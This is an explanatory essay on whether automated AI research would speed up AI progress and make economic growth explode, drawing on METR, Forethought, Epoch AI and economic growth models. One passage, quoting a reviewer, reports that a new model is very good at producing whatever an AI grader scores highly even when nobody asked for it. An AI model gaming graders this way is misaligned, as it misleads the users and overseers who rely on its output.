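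Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) starts from past gains in software efficiency. For each doubling of research effort, the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about 1.4 times. The figure was 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard optimisation method) and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then raised the estimate because better software also makes AI more capable, and lowered it to account for limits such as the supply of chips for experiments. Their best guess is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson reviewed similar evidence and estimated a range of 0.5 to 2.

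Forethought concludes that better software alone has about a 50 percent chance of sustaining acceleration, if people do nothing to slow it. The chance is about 65 percent for a loop in which AI designs better chips, 80 percent for one in which AI and robots build more chips, and 90 percent for all three together. The hardware loops are stronger but slower, because they require building factories. These percentages are judgements, and the software estimate combines data from a few narrow fields with adjustments that affect the result about as much as the data do.

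*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses newer estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who measured research effort by the number of people publishing in a field. Their central values for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but two of the three uncertainty ranges extend below 1. If the average were correct and nothing else slowed progress, each doubling of software quality would take 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about a year and a half.

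That timetable relies on averaged estimates which imply that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress. Most growth models assume it less than doubles the pace, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Scaling both parameters down so that doubling the researchers exactly doubles the pace, while keeping the same return to research, lengthens the year and a half to about two years.

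A more serious problem is that these models treat a better AI researcher as equivalent to a larger number of worse ones, as if enough first-year students could replace the best researcher in the field. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) drops this assumption and divides research into tasks. AI then has to become both cheaper to run and able to do more tasks. If it only becomes cheaper, the tasks it can't do slow the rest of the research, and if it only learns new tasks, the company has to divide the same chips among more tasks.

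Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for the growing range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. Both must exceed 1 for progress to become self-sustaining. In simulations that vary the uncertain inputs, this happens 49 percent of the time. It happens in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

The agreement with Forethought's 50 percent is weaker evidence than it seems, because both estimates rely on historical data about algorithmic efficiency. But in Tadepalli's model, progress can accelerate even if AI never does all the research, as long as the share of tasks left to people shrinks fast enough.

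### Limits inside the laboratory

**Chips for experiments.** Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. If a company suddenly had ten times the researchers but the same chips, many of the researchers would be waiting for results, which was Bradbury's objection to Aschenbrenner.

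In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for scarce chips by looking at how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed. Their results were inconclusive and depend on whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest models. If they must, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't produce an explosion in AI progress. More efficient algorithms would not remove the problem, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and for full-sized training in the same proportion.

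However, experiments may not have to grow. Researchers already use small training runs to predict how large ones will turn out, and more research could improve those predictions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a company could test this by randomly assigning some teams more computing power and others more researchers, but acknowledge that the trial would be expensive. Until somebody runs one, the possible need for larger experiments remains the strongest reason to doubt the loop.

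Some algorithms, including the transformer design behind today's language models, help large models much more than small ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the efficiency of initial training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms may therefore have depended on companies buying more chips, and it would slow if they stopped.

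Cunningham and colleagues accept this evidence but offer another explanation. Companies expected to have more chips every year, so they looked for algorithms that would work well on more chips. If the supply of chips were fixed, human or AI researchers would instead look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academics already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

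**Data.** Some of the progress credited to better algorithms may come from better data. Beren Millidge has argued that most algorithmic progress comes from work such as filtering training text and paying experts for examples. Filtering provides mainly a one-time gain, and the supply of text on the internet is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even today's pace of progress. In mathematics and programming, companies have got around this limit by letting models attempt problems and learn from their successful attempts. This method suits AI research fairly well because many of its results are easy to check.

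Models are much better at carrying out experiments than at choosing them, which still depends largely on human judgement. In one of Anthropic's standard tests, a model tries to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 managed about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. These multiples depend on how slow the original code was, so the 52-fold result does not mean that real training became 52 times as fast.

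Favaro and Clark tested models' judgement on 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction. They showed models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the answer with the researcher's choice. Mythos Preview's answer was rated better 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for the best model of the previous November. But these moments were selected for the researcher's poor choices, and on 127 others where the researcher had chosen well, the models' answers were rated better only about 20 percent of the time. Models are improving, but they are still a long way from replacing a good researcher's judgement.

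OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research staff were using 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents produced. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

Favaro and Clark reply that great ideas are rare and most progress is incremental: researchers make something bigger, find out what breaks and fix it. Even if Claude never develops good judgement, each researcher can direct far more work than before. That supports a large speed-up, but if people must still do a tenth of the work and AI does the rest instantly, research becomes at most ten times as fast. Anthropic has already found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. For research to keep accelerating,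 AI has to keep taking over more of the remaining work.

AI agents may be good at finding cheap improvements but poor at finding the rest. Cunningham and colleagues gave agents the well-known challenge of speeding up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. People kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 for each 1 percent of extra speed. The curve for the agents comes from a single run, which is weak evidence, and a better model might get further before its progress stalls.

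The gains from some improvements are also limited. If two stages of training each use half the computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power used by one of them, the total falls by only about half. AI progress could therefore accelerate in spurts, each ending when AI has used up the gains in the parts of the work it does best.

Each cycle of AI improving AI research can be slow, since a large training run can last three months or more. Ord shows that however large the improvement per cycle, progress can't head towards a mathematical singularity unless the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. Companies can shorten cycles by improving an existing model instead of retraining it from the start, though nobody knows how far that can go. Even without a singularity, progress could be very fast, since four cycles a year with a large gain on each would be enough to transform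 the field.

METR looked for bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no evidence of a major one in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. Infobae reported that METR had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

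## From skill at AI research to human-level office work

Most of the scenarios include little about the step from AI research to other office work. In Aschenbrenner's version, the system that can do an AI engineer's job is also the remote worker that every other firm hires. But a model that is excellent at finding better algorithms may still be bad at accounting, and it may improve at the two jobs at very different speeds.

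### Narrow and broad abilities

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the research loop requires only the narrow ability that helps find better algorithms. A company's research could therefore accelerate for years while its models' broad ability, which other businesses pay for, grows slowly.

Whether broad ability also accelerates depends on how much of each algorithmic gain carries over to it. Suppose every 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency makes algorithms improve 0.5 percent faster, but makes the next improvement add 0.7 percent less to broad ability. Broad progress then slows by about 0.2 percent with each 1 percent rise in efficiency. By the time efficiency has risen 1,000-fold, algorithms are improving about 32 times as fast as at the start, but broad ability is improving at only a quarter of its original pace.

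Economists call the figure of −0.7 a superelasticity because it measures how an elasticity changes. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the superelasticity is close to zero for the Epoch Capabilities Index, so better algorithms keep raising the index as much as before. But the index mostly covers work that is easy to check, so this result is of little help in forecasting office work.

Skill at AI research could carry over less to office work because of how models learn. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own successful attempts, needs quick and clear results. Programming provides them, but sales after a price change may depend more on a competitor's mistake than on the new price. Examples of good work are also scarcer in business than in programming. A huge amount of code is public, but firms keep their budgets and personnel decisions private and never write down much of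 the reasoning behind them.

Developers can pay professionals to write some of the examples they lack. Selling AI to more businesses brings in money for this and generates new data about real work. Cunningham and colleagues include this feedback loop in a larger version of their model, though they expect loops that run through the economy to be slower than the one inside the laboratory.

### Famous theorems and ordinary work

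The results of 2026 show how much the two kinds of ability can differ. In November, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The program Lean can check a version of the proof line by line, and Claude has since shortened that version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #196*. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists similar feats, including a proof that a version of the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks.

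In his newsletter for the same week, Mowshowitz describes AI as still "remarkably bad" at writing. In a review of OpenAI's newest model, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, he finds that the model solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. It is also very good at producing whatever an AI grader will score highly, which may not be what anyone asked for. These are one reviewer's impressions.

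METR tested judgement more directly by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that work whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

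On research tasks at OpenAI, though, AI agents did poorly at some kinds of coding, and a good deal of what they did well looks like ordinary office work. OpenAI measured how often agents completed its researchers' real tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* also gives figures of 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. The percentages don't rank the work by difficulty, because the communication tasks may have been shorter, or the standard for a decent status update lower.

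Research also needs broad abilities, such as choosing good questions and persuading colleagues to drop a favourite project. If AI can't speed up research much further without these abilities, the models that automate research will already have many of a manager's skills. The gap between narrow and broad ability would be widest if large amounts of fast, inexpensive optimisation were enough to automate research.

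### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the most widely used measure of AI's progress towards longer work. METR records how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, runs AI models on the same tasks, and fits a curve that relates a model's chance of success to the time a person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50 percent time horizon as the task length, measured in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a ten-hour horizon may take only twenty minutes to complete or fail a task that takes a person ten hours.

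When Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure at METR, the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and it had been doubling about every seven months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This update adds much longer tasks with checkable answers, most of them still in software, and the best public models reach a horizon of 27 hours on these. It also adds the open-ended tasks on which models did badly, though models are improving on those too.

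A full-time employee works about 167 hours a month and 2,000 hours a year. At the current pace, getting from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.6 doublings, or about 9.5 months, and getting to 2,000 takes 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months. Counting from November 2026, AI would complete half of month-long tasks by September 2027 and half of year-long tasks by October 2028, though other assumptions give later dates.

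| Assumption | 167-hour month | 2,000-hour year |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours now, doubling every 3.6 months | September 2027 | October 2028 |
| The true horizon is 2.3 times shorter | January 2028 | February 2029 |
| AI must succeed 80 percent of the time, and that horizon is a fifth as long | May 2028 | June 2029 |
| Doubling slows to the earlier seven months | June 2028 | July 2030 |

The factor of 2.3 comes from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). METR treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it sometimes rests on few attempts or on an estimate. A systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. At the current pace, that would shift the forecast dates by only about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation,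 but it could still be wrong if METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, a possible bias that remains untested.

Measurements of how long people take on long tasks are the weakest part of the data. In the version of the test that METR (2026) published in January, 31 of 228 tasks would take a person at least eight hours, and METR had timed people on only five of those 31. Good timings for month-long tasks would be extremely expensive.

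The pace of doubling has already sped up once. A forecaster who extrapolated the trend in early 2025, using a doubling time of seven months, would have expected a horizon of about eight hours by now instead of 27. The pace could increase again if AI speeds up research, or slow down if developers run short of chips.

The differences between METR's tasks and real work are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes at length a list of these differences that METR's own researchers compiled for their original tasks. A computer can score every task, so none depends much on taste. No task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize a mistake. Witkin concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace office workers. That goes too far, since a model that can't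 finish a day-long programming task is unlikely to manage a project, but he is right that a long time horizon is far from sufficient to replace them.

### The same measure on real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to test how well these horizons carry over to real tasks. He estimates that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 41 and 33 times as long, respectively, and he argues that the gap is growing.

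The 80 percent threshold makes the gap look especially large. OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which puts their 50 percent horizon at about two or three hours, roughly a tenth of METR's 27 hours. Much of this difference may come from the people used to time the tasks rather than from the AI. METR times skilled programmers who are new to the project, and according to Naam, an expert in the field can be up to ten times as fast, so a task that counts as 20 hours in METR's test might count as two hours at OpenAI.

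Progress on OpenAI's tasks has also been quick. Between March and October, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on the shorter ones in March, so the length they could handle at a given success rate more than doubled in seven months. On METR's trend, it would have nearly quadrupled. The published percentages are too coarse to show whether the actual increase was closer to a doubling or a quadrupling, but they don't suggest that progress on messy work has stalled.

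A tenfold gap delays the forecast by about a year if both horizons double every 3.6 months. If the horizon for real work doubles more slowly, the delay grows with each doubling, so Naam's claim about the trend matters more than his claim about the level.

### Tests of paid office work

AI research is a small part of most economies, so some benchmarks use tasks from other professions. OpenAI's GDPval, introduced in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large industries, including lawyers, accountants, nurses and estate agents. Experienced professionals wrote the tasks from their own work, and others in the same field compared the AI's answer with a human's without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best-scoring model at launch, won or tied just under half of the comparisons. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 won or tied 71 percent.

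OpenAI has since moved to a second, internal version, which it used for the release of GPT-6.2 in November 2026. In most of that release's charts, according to Mowshowitz's review, Anthropic's best models reach about the same top scores as OpenAI's, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at far lower cost. Outsiders can't run the internal version, so they can't easily compare its scores with the earlier ones.

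AI looks much less capable on the Remote Labor Index, where it had scored only 16.1 percent by July 2026. The index's 240 projects took freelancers an average of almost 29 hours each, and evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

The two results are compatible because GDPval is closer to ordinary office work, while the Remote Labor Index is closer to handing over a complete project. A GDPval task takes a professional about seven hours on average and usually produces a document, spreadsheet or set of slides. A Remote Labor Index project may have to produce a working game, where a single corrupt file spoils the whole delivery.

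Neither test includes much of what surrounds a task in a real job. GDPval tasks come with clear instructions and the necessary files, and the AI gets one attempt at each. The Remote Labor Index leaves out projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. GDPval's headline score also records the same loss for a slightly clumsy report that a firm would happily accept and a disastrous one that could put it out of business.

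### Why a job is more than its tasks

An accountant does hundreds of short tasks in a month and perhaps none that takes 167 hours. AI can already do many of the short tasks, so task length can't be the only thing that keeps the accountant employed.

**Reliability.** Suppose a report takes a person four hours, and AI writes an acceptable one half the time. If checking it takes an hour, and the person rewrites every bad report from scratch, the average time is one hour plus half of four, or three hours. The firm saves a quarter of the time but still needs someone who can write the report. If checking takes two hours, the firm saves no time. Quick checks can also miss a lot. Maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, according to a March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes*.

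Errors add up when nobody checks the work. If the risk of a ruinous mistake is the same in every hour, a system with a 27-hour horizon has an 81 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour day without one, but only a 1.4 percent chance of getting through a month of work. Human employees make mistakes too, but they or their colleagues usually notice many of them.

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, argues that AI models can't pick up on the job what an employee of ten years knows, such as which customer always pays late or why the last reorganisation failed. Developers train models in advance to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel, skills that people learn as they go. He takes the spending on this training as a sign that the companies don't expect models to learn well at work any time soon, though they may simply want to sell more software this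 year. Patel acknowledges that advance training has a great advantage, because once one copy of a model has a skill, every copy has it. That helps with Excel, which is the same everywhere, but much less with knowledge specific to one company, such as its customers' habits.

Supporters of the research-first story reply that automated researchers will work out how AI can learn on the job. Patel finds it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis weakens this objection, because Claude helped to solve an even older problem without learning as a child does. But Lean can check a proof, whereas the only convincing test of a system that learns on the job is to let it work for some months. Research on this problem may be slower to automate for the same reason that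 office work is.

**Liability.** An auditor who signs a company's accounts is responsible for them and can lose a licence. An AI system can't be held responsible in this way, so responsibility falls on the firm that uses it or the company that sells it. Insurers could cover the risk once they have enough records of real use to know how often a system fails, but each new model makes some of those records out of date. Until then, a firm may keep a person to review and sign the work, even where the AI makes fewer mistakes.

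Much of office work consists of finding out what other people want and getting them to agree. An AI agent can draft a budget in minutes and then wait a week for the finance director to approve it. As AI does more of the other work, the tasks that still need people become bottlenecks, and Genewein and colleagues expect this to increase the pressure to automate those tasks too. Firms could also reorganise so that fewer decisions pass through people. A company built around AI agents from the start would need less of the coordination that makes existing jobs hard to automate, and it could compete with older firms without having to automate any of their jobs.

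## When automated research makes the whole economy's growth explode

The whole economy's growth can explode, meaning that its growth rate keeps rising, only if the loop extends beyond the AI laboratory. Better AI has to raise output, and the extra output has to pay for more AI.

Economists were modelling this larger loop well before ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, analysed how automating ordinary production and automating research each affect growth. A review by Trammell and Korinek, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, put this and later models into a common framework. Automating production lets machines build more machines, while automating research makes machines better, and the two have quite different effects on growth.

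### Machines that build machines

Today, machines need people to work with them. A bakery that doubles its ovens but keeps the same bakers gets less than twice the bread, so lasting growth has depended on technology that makes each worker more productive. If machines could do the bakers' work and build the ovens, output would depend only on the number and quality of the machines.

Suppose each machine produces half its own value in goods every year, the owners reinvest 60 percent of that, and 5 percent of machines wear out annually. The stock of machines and their output then both grow by 25 percent a year, even with no improvement in technology. If better technology doubles what each machine produces, growth rises to 55 percent. With automated production, growth is therefore fast but steady unless technology keeps improving, in which case it accelerates. The owners could spend more and reinvest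 less, but Trammell and Korinek show that under the usual assumptions about how people weigh present against future consumption, saving can't fall fast enough to prevent the acceleration.

Land and other natural resources would slow this growth but need not stop it. They account for less than 5 percent of income today. If their share held constant at 5 percent, machines did everything else, and technology improved by 1 percent a year, output would grow by about 20 percent a year. With a constant population and only a third of income going to machines, the same technological progress would produce growth of 1.5 percent a year.

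Machines have taken over human work for more than two centuries, yet growth in the leading economies has stayed near 2 percent. Aghion, Jones and Jones explain this with a model in which production consists of many tasks that can't easily substitute for one another. When a machine takes over a task, the workers who did it move to the remaining tasks, which are now the scarce ones. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and plenty of machines, automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year raises output per person by about 2 percent a year. After 70 years, machines do half of the tasks that people did at the start, and growth is still 2 percent. This pattern breaks only when machines can do every task, or when automation outpaces the supply of machines so much that one more machine is worth no more than the workers it could replace.

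Full automation may not require a sudden leap in AI. If someone could build machines that do all human work at some price, however high, and wages keep rising, those machines will eventually be worth buying. Trammell and Korinek conclude that rapid, machine-driven growth will probably come at some point, even if not soon.

### Machines that do research

If AI did all the research while people still did the production, the loop would be much weaker. A 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by 1 percent, which pays for 1 percent more research. By Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole economy, that extra research eventually raises productivity by only about a third of a percent. The next round adds a ninth of a percent, and all the rounds together turn the original 1 percent into 1.5 percent. With a population growing by 1 percent a year, long-run growth in output per person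 would rise from 0.33 to 0.5 percent a year, which is far too slow to count as an explosion.

Much more could change in the years before growth settled down. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the human brain, the world's Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. The stock of those chips has doubled about every ten months, and five more years at that pace would make it 64 times as large. If research effort also grew 64-fold, the economy would eventually become about four times as productive, and the automated researchers might discover how to automate production.

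The economy-wide estimate may be too low for AI. Researchers' average ability has probably fallen as a larger share of people have gone into research, whereas a company can run any number of copies of its best model. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu corrected for this fall and found a return of three fifths instead of one third. That is still below 1, so the loop would still fade. A single large AI system might also combine ideas that no group of separate human brains could hold at once, but nobody has measured how much this would help.

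Other economists think the growth rate has a ceiling, no matter how many researchers there are. One possible reason is that experiments have to follow one another, so a thousand laboratories can't do in a month what one laboratory does in a thousand months. Another is that an inventor profits only until somebody invents something better, so if inventions came fast enough, nobody would have a reason to fund the next one. In an example from Aghion, Jones and Jones, automation even lowers growth, because AI speeds up one of two stages of research and so shortens the time that success at the other stage stays profitable.

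The historical data can't distinguish between a low ceiling on the usefulness of extra researchers and steeply diminishing returns. Bloom and colleagues measured the combined effect of how much extra researchers help at any one time and how fast ideas get harder to find.

If no such ceiling exists, partial automation of production and of research can reinforce each other. In the model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, growth explodes if

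share of research that capital does ÷ (1 − share of production that capital does) > β

where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. From the data of Bloom and colleagues, β is about 3.1 for the whole economy. Even if machines did all the research, they would have to account for about 68 percent of production, compared with roughly 40 percent now. AI would have to take over nearly half of the production work that people still do.

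### A loop through software, chips, research and output

That requirement is so demanding because the model treats all technology as one thing that gets harder to improve at one rate. Davidson and colleagues instead model software research, research on chip quality, general research and the production of goods as separate sectors, and AI can do some of the work in each. The number of effective AI workers depends on how many chips there are, how good they are and how efficiently the software uses them.

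A larger AI workforce then grows further in two ways. In the technological loop, AI workers improve software and chips, so the same spending buys more AI workers. In the economic loop, they raise output, and part of the extra income goes to chips. General research belongs to both loops because it makes the whole economy more productive, which pays for more chips.

A richer economy can order more chips but not more adult workers. For most of history, though, people were part of a similar loop, because more food supported more people, who had more ideas. Michael Kremer used this loop in 1993 to explain why human population growth sped up over a million years. The loop broke down when richer families stopped having more children. When capital replaces labour, the workforce can again grow with output.

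The condition for explosive growth is

fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1 − α)βA) > 1

Each f is the share of one sector's work that AI does: fY in production, fS in software research, fH in chip research and fA in general research. Each β measures how quickly improvements in one technology get harder to find. After the technology improves by 1 percent, research effort must be β percent higher to keep it improving at the same rate. α is capital's share of income without AI, here 40 percent.

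To see where the formula comes from, suppose that the AI workforce grows by 1 percent. Research effort on software rises by fS percent, which eventually makes software fS/βS percent more efficient, and the same reasoning gives the improvement in chips. Output rises by fY percent because AI workers produce more goods. General research also raises output, and this effect is multiplied by 1/(1 − α) as the economy accumulates more buildings and equipment. Chip purchases then rise in proportion to output. Adding these effects gives the percentage by which the AI workforce grows in the next round. Growth speeds up if each round is larger than the last, as with the loop inside the laboratory.

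The size of each term depends mostly on its β:

| Sector | β | Term if AI does all of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Production | none | 1 |
| Software research | 1 | 1 |
| Chip research | 0.2 | 5 |
| General research | 3.1 | 0.54 |

For productivity in the whole economy to keep growing at the same rate, research effort has to increase about 8.6-fold each time productivity doubles. For software it has to double, and for chips it has to rise by only about 15 percent, a smaller increase than nearly all other industries need. The chip figure is consistent with the 18-fold increase in chip researchers that Bloom and colleagues found, because chip density doubled about 22 times over the same period, so each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before.

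### How little automation is enough

If AI does the same share of the work in all four sectors, the terms add up to 7.54 times that share, so growth becomes explosive once AI does about 13 percent of the work. If AI works only on software and chips, it has to do one sixth of that research, or about 17 percent. If it works only on chips, it has to do just over 20 percent of the chip research.

Software research is a borderline case. If AI automates all of it and nothing else, the sum is exactly 1. Software then improves at a constant rate as long as the stock of chips stays the same, but a small change in β would make progress speed up or fade. With Forethought's best guess for the return to software research, 1.2, AI would have to do 83 percent of the work to bring the sum to 1. At the bottom of Forethought's range, 0.4, full automation of software research would leave the sum well below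 1, but automating 12 percent of chip research as well would make up the difference.

If AI does all of the production and none of the research, the sum is again exactly 1, which corresponds to the fast, steady growth expected when machines build machines.

These low thresholds rest heavily on chips, which contribute 5 of the 7.54. Trammell and Korinek note that the estimate holds only if chip research has not benefited from progress in other industries. It surely has, since chip-makers depend on advances in lasers, optics and chemistry, and some of the research effort behind better chips therefore doesn't appear in the industry's own numbers. Chips could also approach physical limits and become harder to improve than they were in the past. If βH were 1, as for software, the thresholds would look like this:

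| Where AI does the work | Share needed if βH = 0.2 | Share needed if βH = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four sectors | 13% | 28% |
| Software and chip research | 17% | 50% |
| Chip research only | 20% | 100% |
| Software research only | 100% | 100% |
| General research only | Not enough even at 100% | Not enough even at 100% |

The exact figure of 13 percent deserves little trust. The broader finding is more reliable, that partial automation in several sectors can make economic growth explode even though fully automating general research can't do so by itself.

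The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks, so AI's share of the work keeps its full weight no matter how much of that work AI does. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks left to people become bottlenecks. Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode in that case if AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

### From the threshold to a singularity in six years

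An economy that passes the threshold can take anywhere from a few years to several centuries to reach the singularity. In the simplest equation for explosive growth, the growth rate rises by ε percent whenever technology improves by 1 percent. The time until the singularity is 1 divided by the product of ε and the initial growth rate. An economy that starts at 2 percent a year takes 500 years if ε is 0.1 and 50 years if ε is 1. If it starts at 30 percent and ε is 1, it takes a little over three years.

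In the simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI does all of the software research and 5 percent of the work in every other sector, and output reaches a singularity within six years. With the β values above, the terms add up to about 1.33, of which 0.25 comes from the small share of chip research that AI does. The initial speed of improvement matters at least as much. Davidson and colleagues base it on recent trends in AI, where software and chips improve by tens of percent a year or more, rather than on productivity growth in the wider economy, which is about 1 percent a year.

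The six years therefore depend on an assumed level of automation, and the simulation doesn't predict when AI will reach it. The assumed full automation of software research is much more demanding than the assumed 5 percent in production, but both are some way off. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI reached about 14 percent of the US economy's tasks in mid-2026 but handled only a tenth of the cases within them, or 1.4 percent of the total, and workers still took part in some of those. Their middle scenario for 2030 has AI doing 12 percent of the total, three quarters of it without a worker, which would be well above 5 percent.

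Another weakness is that the model turns output into more and better chips quickly, while companies need years to build the factories that make new chip designs. This can easily make the last part of the acceleration too abrupt, so a reader can accept the threshold and still reasonably doubt the six-year timeline.

### GATE: an economy that invests in automation

Epoch AI built a second kind of model, *GATE* (2025), a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run online with their own assumptions. Its authors include Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, the two researchers who expect broad automation to come before automated research. The simulation starts with investment in computing power, which is used to train and run more capable AI systems. These systems gradually take over tasks from people, output rises, and part of the additional output goes into further investment.

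The simulation measures AI resources by effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Adding effective compute to training widens the range of tasks that AI can do, and using more of it to run the finished systems increases the number of digital workers available for each of those tasks. The process slows because each additional chip costs more the faster the economy expands its stock of chips, and because the tasks that people still do can hold back the rest. Users can also slow it by adding a resource with a fixed supply, such as land.

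With the model's default settings, world output grows by 23 percent in 2027, which the hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found hard to believe. In the model, the best level of investment in AI for 2025 is $25 trillion. That is 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres, and half of what all the world's workers earn in a year. Epoch AI explains that such a large investment would be worthwhile because AI that could do all work would capture much of that $50 trillion every year. After building the model, Epoch AI's researchers concluded that explosive growth could occur in a wider range of circumstances than they had thought.

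Neither number is a forecast. In *GATE*, a single benevolent planner decides how much the whole world invests, and in the basic version the planner knows exactly how much automation each dollar will eventually buy. Real investors are unsure whether automation will work, and they compete for the profits. Actual investment in 2025 was nowhere near the simulated $25 trillion, so the simulated economy had already diverged from the real one two years before its 23 percent growth. Users can make the planner uncertain about the future or unaware of some of the benefits of research, and either change lowers investment.

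The answer also depends on how much effective compute full automation would need, which *GATE* lists among its highly uncertain inputs. *GATE* also omits the supply of training data, and acknowledges that this could lead it to predict automation too early.

Another omission has the opposite effect. In the simulation, AI research improves chips and algorithms, but AI doesn't contribute to research in medicine, materials or any other field. Epoch AI's team left this out partly because including it often sends output towards infinity, and the planner can't choose the best path when consumption has no limit. *GATE* therefore lacks the general research sector of Davidson and colleagues. Its growth comes mainly from accumulating machines that do human work, and models of that kind frequently predict that growth will level off once AI has automated everything. Both models predict that growth could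 become very fast within years, but their predictions differ after that.

### Why the Anthropic Institute's model finds so small an effect

The model that Korinek and colleagues published at the Anthropic Institute in September 2026 shares two authors with the work on explosions. Anton Korinek wrote the paper on the explosion condition with Davidson, and Charles Jones built the 2017 model with two other economists. Yet in the 2026 model's extreme scenario, faster research raises the economy's stock of ideas by only 0.61 percent by 2030, compared with an economy without AI. The gain is 0.07 percent in the modest scenario and 0.20 percent in the middle one.

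The main reason is how AI affects research in each model. Korinek and colleagues assume that research spending is 3.5 percent of GDP in 2024 and a slightly larger share each year, with or without AI, so AI raises the research budget only by raising GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP in 2030 is 32 percent higher than it would have been, and so is the research budget. Davidson and colleagues assume that millions of AI workers join the research effort directly, which could multiply it many times over.

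Increasing research by a third has little effect within a few years. Without AI, the stock of ideas grows by 1.67 percent a year. A 5 percent larger budget raises that rate to at most about 1.75 percent. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock grows by only 2.02 percent in the final year, and most of the budget increase comes after 2027, which leaves little time for the extra ideas to accumulate. If the research budget stayed at its 2030 level relative to the economy without AI, the stock of ideas would eventually be about 10 percent larger, but that would take decades.

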